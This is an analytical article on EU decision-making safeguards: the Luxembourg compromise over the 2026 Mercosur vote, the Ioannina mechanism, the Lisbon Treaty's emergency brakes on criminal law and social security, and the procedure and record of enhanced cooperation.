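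Opponents of the EU-Mercosur agreement depended on Italy. *The EU-Mercosur deal and Macron's waning influence in Europe* (Escalona and Ramdani) reports that Italy raised objections at the end of 2025 that delayed the signing for a couple of weeks, then withdrew them after obtaining a package of EU funding. On 8 January 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would vote against the agreement. An AFP report carried by European Newsroom (2026) listed Ireland, Poland and Hungary as the other opponents at that point. Austria joined them the next day, Belgium abstained, and the other 21 states approved the agreement.

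The five opponents and Belgium had about 31% of the EU's population. Either Italy or Spain would have taken them well past the 35% threshold for blocking the agreement. Spain, which has about 11% and belongs to Reestman and Beukers' group, could have abstained out of solidarity even if it liked the agreement, much as Britain refused to vote on cereal prices that it wanted. But Spain voted in favour, as did Denmark and Greece.

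No public record shows that France or any other state formally pleaded the Luxembourg compromise. In his announcement, Macron cited a "unanimous political rejection" in France and described the agreement as "from another age", as a government would when explaining a no vote. France and Hungary both filed statements when the Council's written procedure ended on 9 January, but the Council has released only the Hungarian one. The French statement could still show that France pleaded the compromise. According to the Council of the EU's *Public access to documents* (2026), it gives the main reasons for opposing the signature, and publishing it could harm relations with the Mercosur countries. In June, two applicants, one a member of the European Parliament, challenged the refusal to release it.

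If the withheld text does contain a plea, the plea failed, since the EU signed the agreement on 17 January. If it does not, the informal promise of support went untested, and Reestman and Beukers' argument strictly survives. Even then, their argument is weaker because France, which invented the veto, had such a strong domestic case and apparently did not think a plea worth making.

French opponents then turned to other institutions. On 21 January the European Parliament voted by 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Court of Justice whether the agreements were compatible with the treaties (European Parliament, *Résolution demandant l'avis de la Cour de justice*, 2026). The Commission still triggered provisional application on 27 February. Santi (2026), in *Mercosur*, argues that it was only using a power that France had helped to transfer to the EU. In July Uruguay was still pressing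 the EU to complete ratification (Euronews, *Ratify Mercosur or risk losing region to China, Uruguay warns EU*, 2026). By December the trade agreement had been operating for several months, with strong results according to MercoPress' *Mercosur voices concern over EU restrictive trade measures* (2026).

The table lists the main disputes since 1978, including some in which no state is known to have formally pleaded the compromise.

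| Year | State | Subject | Supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Britain | Fisheries agreements with Sweden and the Faroes | None had to declare themselves | The German presidency did not call a vote |
| 1982 | Britain | Farm prices, as leverage over the budget | Denmark, Greece | The Council adopted the prices |
| 1985 | West Germany | Cut of 1.8% in cereal and rapeseed prices | Britain, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland | The Council vote failed; the Commission acted on its own powers |
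| 1993 | France | Trade negotiations with the United States | None known | Public threat only |
| 1996 | Britain | Ban on beef exports | None needed, because Britain used legal vetoes on other matters | A plan to lift the ban, without dates |
| 1999 | Britain | Artists' resale rights | Not named by Reestman and Beukers | Blocked that year; the EU adopted a directive in 2001 |
| 1999 | Spain | Air safety directive | Britain, France | Cited by Reestman and Beukers as a sign that the veto survived |
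| 2005 | Poland | Sugar market reform | Not named by Reestman and Beukers | Ministers agreed on the reform |
| 2014 | Britain | Juncker's nomination | Hungary voted against; France rejected the plea | The European Council nominated Juncker |
| 2026 | France | Mercosur trade agreement (no known plea) | Austria, Hungary, Ireland and Poland voted against; Belgium abstained | The Council approved the agreement |

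## The Ioannina mechanism of 1994 and its return in the Lisbon Treaty

France and its allies lost the Mercosur vote because they fell a few percentage points short of a blocking minority. The Ioannina mechanism is meant for states in that position, and it obliges the Council to keep negotiating. One version applied from 1995 to 2004, and another has applied since 2014.

### Britain, Spain and the 23 votes

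In 1994 the EU had 12 members with 76 weighted votes in the Council. A qualified majority required 54 votes, so 23 could block a proposal. Austria, Finland, Norway and Sweden were preparing to join in 1995. According to Dizie's *Compromesso di Ioannina*, Austria and Sweden were to have four votes each and Finland and Norway three each, which would bring the total to 90. Earlier enlargements had kept the majority at about 71% of the votes. Keeping that share meant raising the majority to 64 and the blocking minority to 27.

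Britain and Spain wanted to keep the blocking minority at 23 votes. Britain had ten votes, like Germany, France and Italy, so it could block a proposal together with one other large state and Denmark, which had three. If the threshold rose to 27, two large states would need seven more votes, either from Spain or from at least two smaller countries.

González Saquero's *La mayoría cualificada en el Consejo de la UE* describes Britain's and Spain's motives as different and not very clear. Britain wanted to resist further integration. At first it also wanted to stop decisions that favoured the free-spending south, but it dropped that argument once Spain became its ally. Spain said the southern members had to be able to defend themselves against a northern majority. But Spain, Italy, Greece and Portugal had 28 votes between them and could still have blocked a proposal under the higher blocking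 threshold. Spain then objected on grounds of democratic legitimacy that a decision could pass against states with 28% of the EU's population.

The other governments, the European Parliament and the Commission's president resisted, and Britain and Spain threatened to veto the enlargement. The foreign ministers settled the dispute in late March 1994 at an informal meeting in Ioannina, a town in north-western Greece. John Major had sent his foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, to defend the figure of 23. Hurd found little support, and European Voice (1995), a Brussels newspaper, later described the compromise as a way for him to retreat with honour.

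The blocking minority went up, as most governments wanted. In return, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision concerning the taking of decisions by qualified majority* (1994) gave some protection to opponents with 23 to 26 votes, who could have blocked a proposal under the old threshold but not the new one. If they announced their opposition, the Council would "do all in its power" to find, within a reasonable time, a solution that at least 68 of the 90 votes could support. That would leave at most 22 votes against, one fewer than the old blocking minority. The Council promised to aim for the majority that Britain and Spain had wanted to make compulsory.

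Norwegian voters rejected membership that November, which left 15 members and 87 votes. The majority became 62 and the blocking minority 26. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision concerning the taking of decisions by qualified majority* (1 January 1995) therefore narrowed the range to 23 to 25 opposing votes and lowered the target to 65, which again allowed at most 22 votes against. González Saquero mentions this amendment but quotes the original figures, including the target of 68, as the final text. A target of 68 out of 87 votes would have required more agreement than the governments ever promised.

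### How often states used the first version

The first known use was in October 1995, when agriculture ministers discussed a proposal to let governments compensate farmers who had lost income because other members' currencies had fallen. Britain, Italy and Sweden opposed it with 24 votes, two short of a blocking minority. Douglas Hogg, the British minister, told Parliament that he had invoked the Ioannina decision, according to Hansard (1995).

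The Commission then changed its proposal so that it could end the payments in their second or third year if exchange rates moved back in the farmers' favour, according to a press report held by European Sources Online. Officials called the change mainly cosmetic, since the Commission would have prevented overcompensation anyway, but it persuaded Sweden to vote for the measure. Britain abstained and Italy voted against, according to the European Parliament's *National aid granted in compensation for losses of agricultural income*.

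Britain and Italy together had 20 votes, so 67 were in favour, two more than the target. The mechanism had produced a broader majority, as intended, but its members reached the target by winning over Sweden, which had only four votes, and did not have to satisfy Britain or Italy.

The other recorded use was in December 1996, when the telecommunications ministers discussed opening postal services to competition. Britain, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden were in the minority with 25 votes, one too few to block a decision. Hansard's *Written Answers* (2008) records that when a member of the House of Lords asked for a full count, the British government could identify only these two cases. The government added that states had also used the compromise in informal negotiations, whose results do not appear in the Council's formal record.

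Journalists gave different accounts of past attempts to use the mechanism when it returned to the news in 2007. Taylor (2007), in *The reform treaty*, reported that Spain had once tried and been turned down, and that Hogg had tried and failed at the height of the British beef crisis. DW's *The EU Treaty* (2007) mentioned only one attempt, a failed one over Portuguese sardines. Taylor also quoted Jo Leinen, a German member of the European Parliament, who believed that nobody had ever used the mechanism.

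The account of Hogg's attempt over beef probably describes the October 1995 invocation but gets the subject wrong. The minister is the same, but the EU did not ban British beef until March 1996. The Spanish attempt and the sardine dispute may also be the same case, though neither account gives a date. If the other governments refused to apply the mechanism, that would explain why Britain did not count the case.

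González Saquero also cites research by the Council specialists Fiona Hayes-Renshaw and Helen Wallace, who studied three disputes in which the opponents had enough votes to invoke the mechanism but did not. The disputes concerned Greek aid for transporting fruit and vegetables, a transport agreement with Switzerland, and subsidies for shipbuilding.

### Poland's campaign in 2007

The first version lapsed in November 2004, when new vote weights under the Treaty of Nice took effect. By then Poland had persuaded the other governments to put a revised version into the planned European constitution, which French and Dutch voters rejected in 2005. EU leaders met in June 2007 to agree on a replacement for the constitution, which became the Lisbon Treaty. Most wanted to keep the constitution's voting rule, which counts both states and population and still applies today.

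Poland objected that a population rule would give Germany too much power, and proposed weighting each state's vote by the square root of its population. Germany had about 2.2 times as many people as Poland, but under this method its vote would have had only about 1.5 times the weight. Supporters argue that the method gives citizens of every country equal influence. The chance that one voter will decide a national election falls roughly with the square root of the number of voters, so a government's weight in the Council should rise with the square root to compensate.

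The Polish delegation arrived insisting it was prepared to die for the square-root voting formula. Chancellor Angela Merkel, chairing the summit, threatened to start the treaty negotiations without Poland's agreement. Poland gave up the formula in return for a delay. The new rule would start in November 2014, and until the end of March 2017 any state could ask for a vote under the old rule. Then, at about 3.30 a.m. on 23 June, the Poles asked for changes to the Ioannina mechanism as well. The other leaders agreed to make it much easier to invoke from 2017. A senior diplomat told Taylor that the aim was to "provide psychological reassurance".

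Within a week Jarosław Kaczyński, the Polish prime minister, said that states could use the mechanism to delay a decision for two years. The Portuguese prime minister, José Sócrates, and the Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso, replied that there had been a misunderstanding. Officials who had attended the final talks told Taylor that nobody had mentioned two years to the Poles. Poland was still arguing in October that two years was a "reasonable time", according to DW, and it also wanted the mechanism to be legally binding. It did not get two years, but a protocol to the Lisbon Treaty made the mechanism very hard to repeal.

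### What the current text requires

*Council Decision of 13 December 2007* (Council of the European Union, 2009), or Decision 2009/857/EC, has seven short articles. Articles 1 to 3 applied from 1 November 2014 to 31 March 2017, and Articles 4 to 6 have applied since 1 April 2017.

Article 1 set the first threshold at three quarters of the population, or three quarters of the number of states, needed for a blocking minority. If states that met this threshold indicated their opposition to a qualified majority decision, the Council had to discuss the issue.

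Article 2 required the Council to do all in its power to find a satisfactory solution to the opponents' concerns within a reasonable time and without breaching any compulsory time limit in EU law.

Article 3 required the Council's president to take any initiative needed to widen agreement, with the Commission's help and in line with the Council's rules of procedure. The other members had to assist.

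**Article 4** lowered both thresholds to 55% from 1 April 2017.

**Articles 5 and 6** repeat Articles 2 and 3 for the period since then.

**Article 7** brought the decision into force together with the Lisbon Treaty, on 1 December 2009.

The share of a blocking minority that opponents need to invoke the mechanism has fallen from about 88% in 1995 (23 of 26 votes) to 75% from 2014 and 55% since 2017. But the current text has no equivalent of the old target of 65 votes, so the Council has no numerical standard for a satisfactory solution.

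The preamble presents the decision as a way to smooth the transition to the new voting rule, but Articles 4 to 6 have no end date. Under Protocol 9 to the Lisbon Treaty, the European Council must discuss any draft that would amend or repeal the decision, and reach a consensus, before the Council can consider it. This includes drafts that would change the decision's scope or meaning indirectly by altering another EU law. González Saquero argues that without the protocol, the decision would be an ordinary internal rule that a simple majority of ministers could change. The consensus requirement lets one head of government block the mechanism's repeal, although the mechanism itself does not let a single government block other decisions.

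The decision also sets no deadline. EU rules give the Council three months to act at the second reading of a law but set no limit at the first. Taylor treated the three months as a general limit and so thought that no delay could last longer. The opponents still cannot prolong the talks indefinitely, because the majority can vote once a "reasonable time" has passed. The decision does not specify who judges when that time is up.

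Lawyers disagree about what would happen if the Council ignored the mechanism and voted at once. Paolo Ponzano argues that the Court of Justice could check only whether the measure had the majority the treaty requires, so the consequences would be mainly political. González Saquero thinks the Court could annul the measure if the Council had refused outright to continue the discussion, or had kept it so short that it amounted to a refusal. He points out that in 1988 the Court annulled a directive because the Council had broken its own rules on written votes. That precedent favours his view, but even he doubts that judges could rule on whether ministers had done everything in their power or whether a solution was satisfactory, so a Council that held one serious further discussion would probably be safe from annulment.

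### Which states could invoke it today

The population threshold is 55% of the 35% needed for a block, or 19.25%, which is about 87 million people on the Council's figures for 2026. The threshold by number of states is 55% of the 13 needed for a block, or 7.15, which rounds up to eight. Five states are enough for proposals that come from neither the Commission nor the High Representative.

Germany has 18.47% of the EU's population, almost enough to invoke the mechanism alone. It is short by 0.78 percentage points, or about 3.5 million people, which Denmark or Austria could make up. The four-state minimum for a blocking minority does not apply to the mechanism, so two large states can invoke it together.

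The table applies the thresholds to some real groups of states, and to the eight smallest members for comparison. None of these groups could block a Commission proposal. Most of the population shares are approximate.

| Group | States | Share of population | Could it invoke the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany alone | 1 | 18.47% | No |
| Germany and France | 2 | 33.65% | Yes, by population |
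| Opponents of the Mercosur agreement (France, Austria, Hungary, Ireland, Poland) | 5 | 29% | Yes, by population |
| Remaining supporters of the Luxembourg veto (France, Denmark, Greece, Ireland, Spain) | 5 | 31% | Yes, by population |
| Visegrád group (Poland, Czechia, Hungary, Slovakia) | 4 | 14% | No |
| "New Hanseatic League" of 2018 (the Netherlands, Ireland, and the Nordic and Baltic members) | 8 | 11% | Yes, by number of states |
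| The eight smallest members | 8 | 3% | Yes, by number of states |

France could therefore have invoked the mechanism over the Mercosur agreement with only Poland's support, but there is no public sign that it did. More discussion would have helped France little, since it had already spent a year looking for allies.

### Does the mechanism matter?

When the House of Lords European Union Committee examined the Lisbon Treaty, its witnesses disagreed about how much the revived mechanism would matter. The legal scholar Damian Chalmers expected the 2017 threshold to be significant because states with 19.25% of the population "can block legislation" (*Tenth Report*). That overstates the opponents' power, since the text entitles them only to further discussion. Wallace, who had just reread Hurd's account of the 1994 negotiations, called the original decision "useless in practice" because states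 had invoked it only on fairly trivial issues (*Minutes of Evidence*, 2007). She expected much the same of the new version.

In evidence that González Saquero quotes, Sir Stephen Wall, a former British ambassador to the EU, described how the first version worked informally. A minister whose interests were at stake would sometimes tell the chair that the Council was in Ioannina territory. After a brief consultation, one of the opponents would usually change sides, and the measure would go ahead about three minutes later. His account fits what happened in October 1995, when a small concession won over Sweden. It also suggests that the mechanism could help the majority as much as the minority, by giving the chair time to find the opponent who was easiest to satisfy.

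The mechanism may have a hidden influence on negotiations. Wallace told the committee that voting rules have most of their effect long before a formal decision, while officials and ministers are still negotiating. A presidency that knows a group can demand more talks may offer concessions earlier, and no record would show why. González Saquero also expects most of the effect to be invisible, though he calls the mechanism a diplomatic weapon that is "not very lethal". In 2009 he thought it would do little better than its predecessor, but allowed that he might be wrong because the threshold was lower.

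No use of the mechanism since 2014 appears to be publicly known. This is weak evidence that states have not used it, because informal uses leave few traces. When a member of the British Parliament asked about the mechanism in September 2015, the minister for Europe, David Lidington, replied that the government kept no central record of when or why states had invoked it, according to Parallel Parliament's *EU Law* (2015).

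Still, the lower threshold makes the absence of reported uses more significant. Since 2017, Germany and almost any one other member have been able to invoke the mechanism, as have any eight states. If it brought substantial concessions, governments would have had many chances to use it and some reason to publicise it at home. It probably adds little to what the Council does anyway, since ministers usually prefer broad agreement and keep talking without being obliged to. The mechanism has kept more of its appeal as reassurance, and Britain's 2016 settlement with the other members included a variant for states outside the euro.

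A short delay could help a state more if it expects circumstances to change soon. The Council's presidency passes to another country every six months, and an election can turn a supporter of a proposal into an opponent. In theory, a few more weeks of compulsory discussion could decide the outcome, but this did not happen in either of the two recorded invocations.

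## The Lisbon Treaty's emergency brakes on criminal law and social security

An emergency brake lets one government halt a draft law by itself, which the Ioannina mechanism does not allow. The Lisbon Treaty created such brakes for criminal law and for the social security rights of people who move between member states for work.

### The price of majority voting

Before Lisbon, the Council needed unanimity in both fields. Any one state could therefore block a criminal law measure, according to the British government's *Review of the Balance of Competences* (Home Office and Ministry of Justice, 2014). The EU's criminal law powers were also narrower. *The scope of eurocrimes and their possible extension* (Udvarhelyi, 2025) explains that the earlier treaty mentioned only organised crime, terrorism and drug trafficking as subjects for common minimum rules. The Lisbon Treaty lists ten areas of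 crime, lets the Council adopt directives on them by qualified majority, and allows the Commission to take a state to court if it fails to apply them. A government could now lose a vote on what counts as a crime and then face legal action for not changing its criminal code.

National systems differ enough to make this a real possibility. Udvarhelyi points out that the same conduct can be a crime in one member state, an administrative offence in another and lawful in a third. Procedures differ too. In Spain a judge investigates together with a prosecutor, while in England a prosecutor works from evidence the police have gathered, which the prosecution and defence then contest in court. A common rule on evidence could suit one of these systems and disrupt the other.

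In social security, the worry was mainly about money. EU law lets workers add up the periods they were insured in different countries and draw benefits while living abroad. Each state finances its own system, so a majority of governments could raise costs for a state that had voted against them.

Herlin-Karnell (2010), in *The Lisbon Treaty*, describes the criminal law brake as one way of persuading states to give up control of the field. The legal commentary *Articles 82* adds that the treaty's drafters balanced the brake with an easier form of enhanced cooperation, so that one reluctant government could not hold back all the others. In 2022 SWP, a research institute in Berlin, proposed a similar bargain that would extend majority voting to more subjects and add emergency clauses to protect core national interests. The clauses were meant to reassure small and medium-sized states, which feared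 that the others would regularly outvote them.

### Social security: inaction kills the proposal

Article 48 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* contains the social security brake. Any minister in the Council can use it against a draft law on benefits for migrant workers and their dependants by declaring that the draft would affect important aspects of the national system, "including its scope, cost or financial structure", or the system's financial balance. A government can therefore object on the basis of cost alone, even if the draft would not change the design of its benefits.

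The minister may then ask for the matter to go to the European Council. This suspends the legislative procedure. No other state has to support the request, and the Council does not vote on whether it is justified. The heads of government must discuss the draft and have four months to choose among three endings:

- They can send the draft back to the Council. The procedure then resumes, and the objecting state can still lose the vote.
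- They can ask the Commission for a new proposal, in which case the original one falls.
- They can take no action, and the original proposal also falls.

A declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty, published with the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, confirms that the European Council acts by consensus here. The objecting state's leader takes part in that consensus. If he or she refuses to send the draft back, the proposal lapses after four months, and the other 26 cannot prevent it.

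The protection does not cover EU laws on the rights of immigrants from outside the EU, although these can also affect benefits and have similar costs. For these laws, the affected state has only an assurance, in another declaration, that its interests "will be duly taken into account".

### Criminal law: nine states can go ahead

Two identical brakes in *Part Three Union Policies and Internal Actions* of the same treaty apply to criminal law. Article 82(3) covers directives on criminal procedure, such as rules on the admissibility of evidence and the rights of suspects and victims. Article 83(3) covers directives that define offences and set penalties. These may concern ten listed areas of crime, including terrorism, human trafficking, money laundering and computer crime, as well as offences that prove essential for enforcing another EU policy, such as the rules against market abuse.

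A minister who considers that a draft directive would affect "fundamental aspects" of their country's criminal justice system may ask to refer it to the European Council. Unlike in Article 48, cost is not a ground, and "fundamental" sounds more demanding than that article's "important aspects". As under Article 48, the request suspends the procedure, and the leaders have four months to reach a consensus. If they do, they send the draft back and the Council resumes work on it.

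If the leaders disagree, at least nine states can go ahead with the draft among themselves. They must notify the Parliament, the Council and the Commission within the same four months, and the treaty then treats their enhanced cooperation as authorised. Herlin-Karnell notes that they do not have to send the Commission a request setting out the scope and aims of their cooperation, and that the Council does not have to find that the cooperation is a last resort. The Parliament also loses its usual say over whether to authorise the group.

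The third possible outcome is that the leaders disagree and fewer than nine states want to proceed. Under Article 48 the proposal would then fail, but Articles 82 and 83 have no such rule. Udvarhelyi concludes that the legislative procedure cannot continue, which would leave the draft suspended. Halberstam and Möllers (2009), in *The German Constitutional Court says "Ja zu Deutschland!"*, also observe that the leaders do not appear to be able to ask for a new proposal. The Commission could presumably still withdraw the draft and write a milder one on its own initiative. The immediate result for the objecting state is the same as under Article 48, since its law does not change.

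The nine-state route makes the criminal law brake much weaker against a group of states determined to go ahead. Herlin-Karnell and Udvarhelyi both call the brake a "mini opt-out", since the objecting state can keep its own law but cannot stop the others from changing theirs. Article 48, which covers social security, has no equivalent route. Supporters of a failed social security law could try the general procedure for enhanced cooperation, but it would help them less, because adding up a worker's insurance records from two countries requires both countries to take part.

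The criminal law brakes also leave out a large part of the field. Under Article 82(1) the EU can require courts and police to recognise decisions made in other member states, and Herlin-Karnell points out that no brake applies to these measures. These measures can be just as sensitive as those the brakes cover. The British study reports that, for certain acts, they commonly remove the need to check that the conduct is a crime in both countries, which caused debate in the British Parliament over Holocaust denial and abortion. A government that objects to enforcing another country's orders on such matters needs a blocking minority to stop such a measure.

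Article 86 uses almost the same procedure for the opposite purpose, to help a measure's supporters get around a veto. It lets the Council create a European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes crimes against the EU's financial interests, only by unanimity. If one state refuses, at least nine supporters can ask to suspend the procedure and refer the draft to the European Council. The leaders have four months to reach a consensus, and if they fail, nine states can go ahead without further authorisation. Supporters took this route in 2017, and the office now exists. Article 87 contains a similar clause for operational cooperation between police forces.

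### Who decides what is "fundamental"?

The treaty does not define what counts as a fundamental aspect of a criminal justice system. Drawing mainly on German legal scholars, Udvarhelyi concludes that each state alone decides which of its principles qualify, whether or not other states or the EU institutions agree. His examples include the principle of no punishment without guilt, the ban on retroactive criminal laws, and the rules on whether a company can commit a crime. The wording of the clauses supports him, since the minister only has to "consider" that the draft would affect a fundamental aspect. Öberg (2021), in *Exit, Voice and Consensus*, also describes the brake as a powerful discretionary right and a "quasi-veto".

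One possible check on abuse of the brake is the duty of sincere cooperation that member states owe each other and the EU. Udvarhelyi accepts that the Commission could bring infringement proceedings against a government that abused the brake, and the Court of Justice could then indirectly review the government's reasons for using it. The Court would probably find it difficult to tell a state that a principle of its criminal law was not fundamental. It could more easily condemn an obvious misuse, such as holding up a directive on money laundering to win a concession on the budget. Britain tried something similar with farm prices in 1982, but the other governments voted anyway. They could not do that under an emergency brake, because a request suspends the procedure whatever they think of the reasons.

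The Court might find a social security plea easier to assess, because claims about cost can be checked against figures. But infringement cases usually take years, so a judgment would probably come long after the four months had ended. Suing the European Council for letting a social security proposal lapse would also be difficult, because Article 48 expressly permits it to take no action.

National law can restrict the use of the brake more effectively. On 30 June 2009 the German Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany's minister may pull it only if instructed by the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, and in some cases also by the Bundesrat, which represents the regional governments. The court wanted to strengthen parliament's control over European decisions, but Halberstam and Möllers argue that it made the brake harder to use, because a German government that strongly objects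 to a directive cannot stop it if parliament disagrees, is deadlocked or fails to act. They also point out that the court did not mention the European Council, where the matter goes next, so parliament could order the minister to pull the brake and the chancellor could then agree to release it.

The ruling probably also affects negotiations, because the other governments have reason to doubt a threat to use the brake from a German minister who lacks parliament's support.

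### A brake that nobody has pulled

The British study reported in December 2014 that no member state had used the criminal law brake, and Udvarhelyi wrote the same in 2025. Governments had plenty of opportunities to use it. Udvarhelyi lists 12 directives on offences and penalties adopted since the Lisbon Treaty, and *Articles 82* describes another four on the rights of suspects and victims. The social security brake is less well documented, but no use of it appears to be publicly known.

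It is harder to tell whether the threat of a brake has changed any of these directives. Udvarhelyi thinks the brake could easily become mainly a means of political pressure, but he gives no example of a negotiation where it did. The best evidence that drafters accommodated objections early is in the directives themselves. Some member states reject criminal liability for companies because they believe that only a person can be guilty. All but one of the directives on the listed crimes require states to punish companies but let them use civil or administrative penalties. The exception does not deal with companies. A draft requiring criminal convictions for companies would have given the objecting states a strong reason to pull the brake.

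This doesn't prove that the brake produced the compromise. The EU used similar wording in criminal law measures before 2009, when every state had a veto, and the drafters may simply have kept it. Council members also normally accommodate each other, whatever the subject. But Öberg's review of EU criminal legislation concludes that majority rule appears to drive decisions in this field more than general agreement does. Udvarhelyi also finds that the newer directives cover more conduct and set harsher penalties than the measures they replaced, which would be surprising if governments were softening every text to avoid a brake.

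His own explanation is that member states share most of their fundamental principles. If a draft violated one of them, many governments would object and the draft would fail to win a majority, so nobody would need the brake. This is plausible for a principle such as the ban on retroactive punishment. It is less plausible for a country with an unusual legal system, which is the country the brake should help most.

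Several of the countries most likely to use the brake had opt-outs from EU criminal law. Denmark does not take part in new criminal legislation. Britain and Ireland, whose courts rely heavily on precedent, negotiated the right to decide within three months whether to join each proposal. They could avoid a directive they disliked without arguing that it would damage their legal systems or referring the dispute to other leaders. If they joined, they were bound by the final text, so the brake could still have been useful if a draft changed for the worse. Ireland has kept this right since Britain left the EU and, according to the European Parliament's *An area of freedom, security and justice*, has opted in to around 70% of measures in areas such as police cooperation. The opt-outs cannot be the whole explanation, because Malta and Cyprus also have legal systems influenced by English law and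 have no such choice.

Unanimity also keeps some of the most divisive subjects from reaching the stage where a brake could apply. Every government in the Council must agree to add a new area of crime to the treaty's list. In 2021 the Commission proposed adding hate speech and hate crime, but the Council has not agreed. A single opposing state can therefore prevent the Commission from proposing a directive on hate speech under Article 83(1). The Council did agree in 2022 to add violations of EU sanctions, and a directive followed in 2024.

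Concern for their reputation may also deter governments from using the brake, though there is little direct evidence for this. A minister who pulled it would have to explain to voters and to 26 other leaders why the country was holding up a law against something such as child abuse or terrorism. Joining a blocking minority attracts less attention. A government may also hold back because it wants the others to accommodate it on the next proposal.

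The nine-state route is a less convincing explanation. It gives a government little reason to use the brake to stop a law throughout the EU, since the others can adopt the law anyway. But a government that only wants to protect its own criminal code achieves that when the others proceed without it. The route should make the brake easier for that government to use, because it does less harm to its partners. The brake in Article 48 also appears never to have been used, even though nine states have no such shortcut there, which is another reason to doubt that the route explains much.

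### One directive from plea to outcome

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 the Commission proposes a directive on computer crime that would require criminal convictions for companies. National parliaments have eight weeks, until 29 March, to object that the EU should leave the matter to member states. If a quarter of them do, the Commission must review the proposal. Ireland has until 1 May to decide whether to join the negotiations as a full participant, and Denmark stays out.

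One government believes that only people can commit crimes. It spends the summer looking for allies but finds too few for a blocking minority. The treaty sets no deadline for using the brake, but the government has to act while the directive is still a draft. On 11 October, when the other ministers are ready to approve the text, its minister asks for the draft to be referred to the European Council. The procedure stops, and the leaders have until 11 February 2028 to reach agreement. They normally meet in October and December, so they will probably discuss the dispute at only two regular summits.

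At the December summit the leaders might agree to let states fine companies through administrative authorities instead of convicting them. They would then send the draft back to the Council. The ministers would still have to amend the text, and the Parliament would have to accept it. If the Parliament insisted on criminal convictions, the negotiations would continue, and the objecting state might lose a later vote. The treaty does not expressly prevent that state from invoking the emergency brake again.

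If the December summit fails, the supporters have about two months to form a group of nine. They must send their notification before the deadline, so they cannot safely wait until it passes to confirm that there is a disagreement. If 15 states send theirs in January, they can negotiate the directive with the Parliament and adopt it for themselves, while the objecting state keeps its law unchanged. Companies operating across the EU would then face criminal liability in some countries and not in others. If only eight states were willing, the draft would stay suspended.

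A social security proposal with the same dates would end differently. In December, the objecting government's leader could refuse to send it back and then do nothing more. The proposal would lapse on 11 February, even if the other 26 governments supported it, and the Commission would have to submit a new one.

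## Enhanced cooperation: how the others go ahead without the objector

Nine states that go ahead after a criminal law brake get authorisation automatically. Supporters of other blocked proposals have to follow the full procedure for enhanced cooperation, which the Treaty of Amsterdam introduced in 1999 and nobody used until 2010.

### The procedure

Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, the Council may authorise a group of at least nine states to go ahead only as a last resort, once it has established that the EU as a whole cannot achieve the same objectives within a reasonable period. The group cannot legislate in fields where only the EU may act, such as customs duties and trade policy. If France had found enough allies to block the Mercosur trade agreement, the agreement's supporters could not have used enhanced cooperation to conclude it without France.

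Under Article 329 of the companion treaty (*Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*), the states concerned send the Commission a request specifying the scope and objectives of their plan. The Commission either makes a proposal to the Council or explains why it will not. If it makes one, the European Parliament must consent, and then all 27 ministers vote. A qualified majority is enough to authorise the group, even on a subject where the law itself would need unanimity. A government that vetoes a common tax therefore cannot by itself stop the others from adopting that tax among themselves. In foreign policy, a single government can block the group, because the Council must authorise it unanimously.

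Once the group exists, every minister may join its debates, but only those from participating states vote, and only their votes count towards unanimity or a qualified majority. The participating states also pay the costs, apart from the institutions' administrative expenses, unless the whole Council unanimously decides otherwise (EUR-Lex's *Article 332*, 2016).

Any other member state can join later if it accepts the laws the group has already adopted and meets any conditions in the original authorisation. Outside foreign policy, the Commission has four months to confirm that the newcomer qualifies. If the Commission twice finds that the newcomer does not qualify, the state can take the matter to the Council, where only the existing participants vote.

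Articles 326 and 327 protect the states that stay out. The group must not undermine the EU's internal market, create barriers to trade between member states or distort competition, and it must respect the outsiders' rights. In return, the outsiders must not obstruct the group.

### Six uses in 16 years

*The Instrument of Enhanced Cooperation* (Böttner 2022) lists five uses of the procedure up to 2017, and the Ukraine loan is the sixth. Each delay in the table runs from when the Council recorded that unanimity was impossible, except the loan's, which runs from the day EU leaders gave up on an earlier plan.

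| Subject | Authorised | Law adopted | Participants at the start | Delay after deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law applicable to divorce | July 2010 | 20 December 2010 | 14: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain | 30 months |
| Unitary patent | 10 March 2011 | 17 December 2012 | 25: all except Italy and Spain | 24 months |
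| Financial transaction tax | 22 January 2013 | Never adopted | 11: Austria, Belgium, Estonia, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain | No end |
| Property of international couples | 9 June 2016 | 24 June 2016 | 18: all except Britain, Denmark, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Slovakia | Nearly 7 months |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office | Automatic | 12 October 2017 | 20: all except Britain, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden | 8 months |
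| Ukraine loan | 29 January 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 24: all except Czechia, Hungary, Slovakia | 10 weeks, or 4 months including the budget guarantee |

The delays have become much shorter, but they don't include the years the Council first spent seeking unanimity. The Commission proposed the property rules in 2011, and the Council recorded the deadlock only in December 2015. By then the text was almost ready, so the participants could adopt it 15 days after getting authorisation.

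The divorce rules decide which country's law applies when the spouses have links to more than one. Sweden objected because its courts might have had to apply foreign laws that made divorce harder. According to Wolfstädter and Kreilinger's *European Integration via Flexibility Tools* (2017), ten states asked to go ahead without Sweden in 2008, but the Commission did not make a proposal until 2010. Most of the 30 months were therefore spent waiting for the Commission.

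The prosecutor's office shows that governments can change their minds. When the Commission proposed it in 2013, 14 chambers of national parliaments in 11 countries formally objected. Wolfstädter and Kreilinger found that four years and many amendments later, five of those countries were among the 20 founding participants. The Netherlands and Malta joined in 2018, and Poland and Sweden in 2024.

The financial transaction tax is the only enhanced cooperation project that failed after being authorised. The Commission proposed the tax for the whole EU in 2011, and Böttner notes that its supporters turned to enhanced cooperation relatively quickly because other states opposed it in principle. The rate would have been 0.1% on trades in shares and bonds and 0.01% on derivatives. The tax would have applied if either side of a trade was established in a participating state, so a London bank dealing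 with a Frankfurt bank would have been liable even though Britain stayed out.

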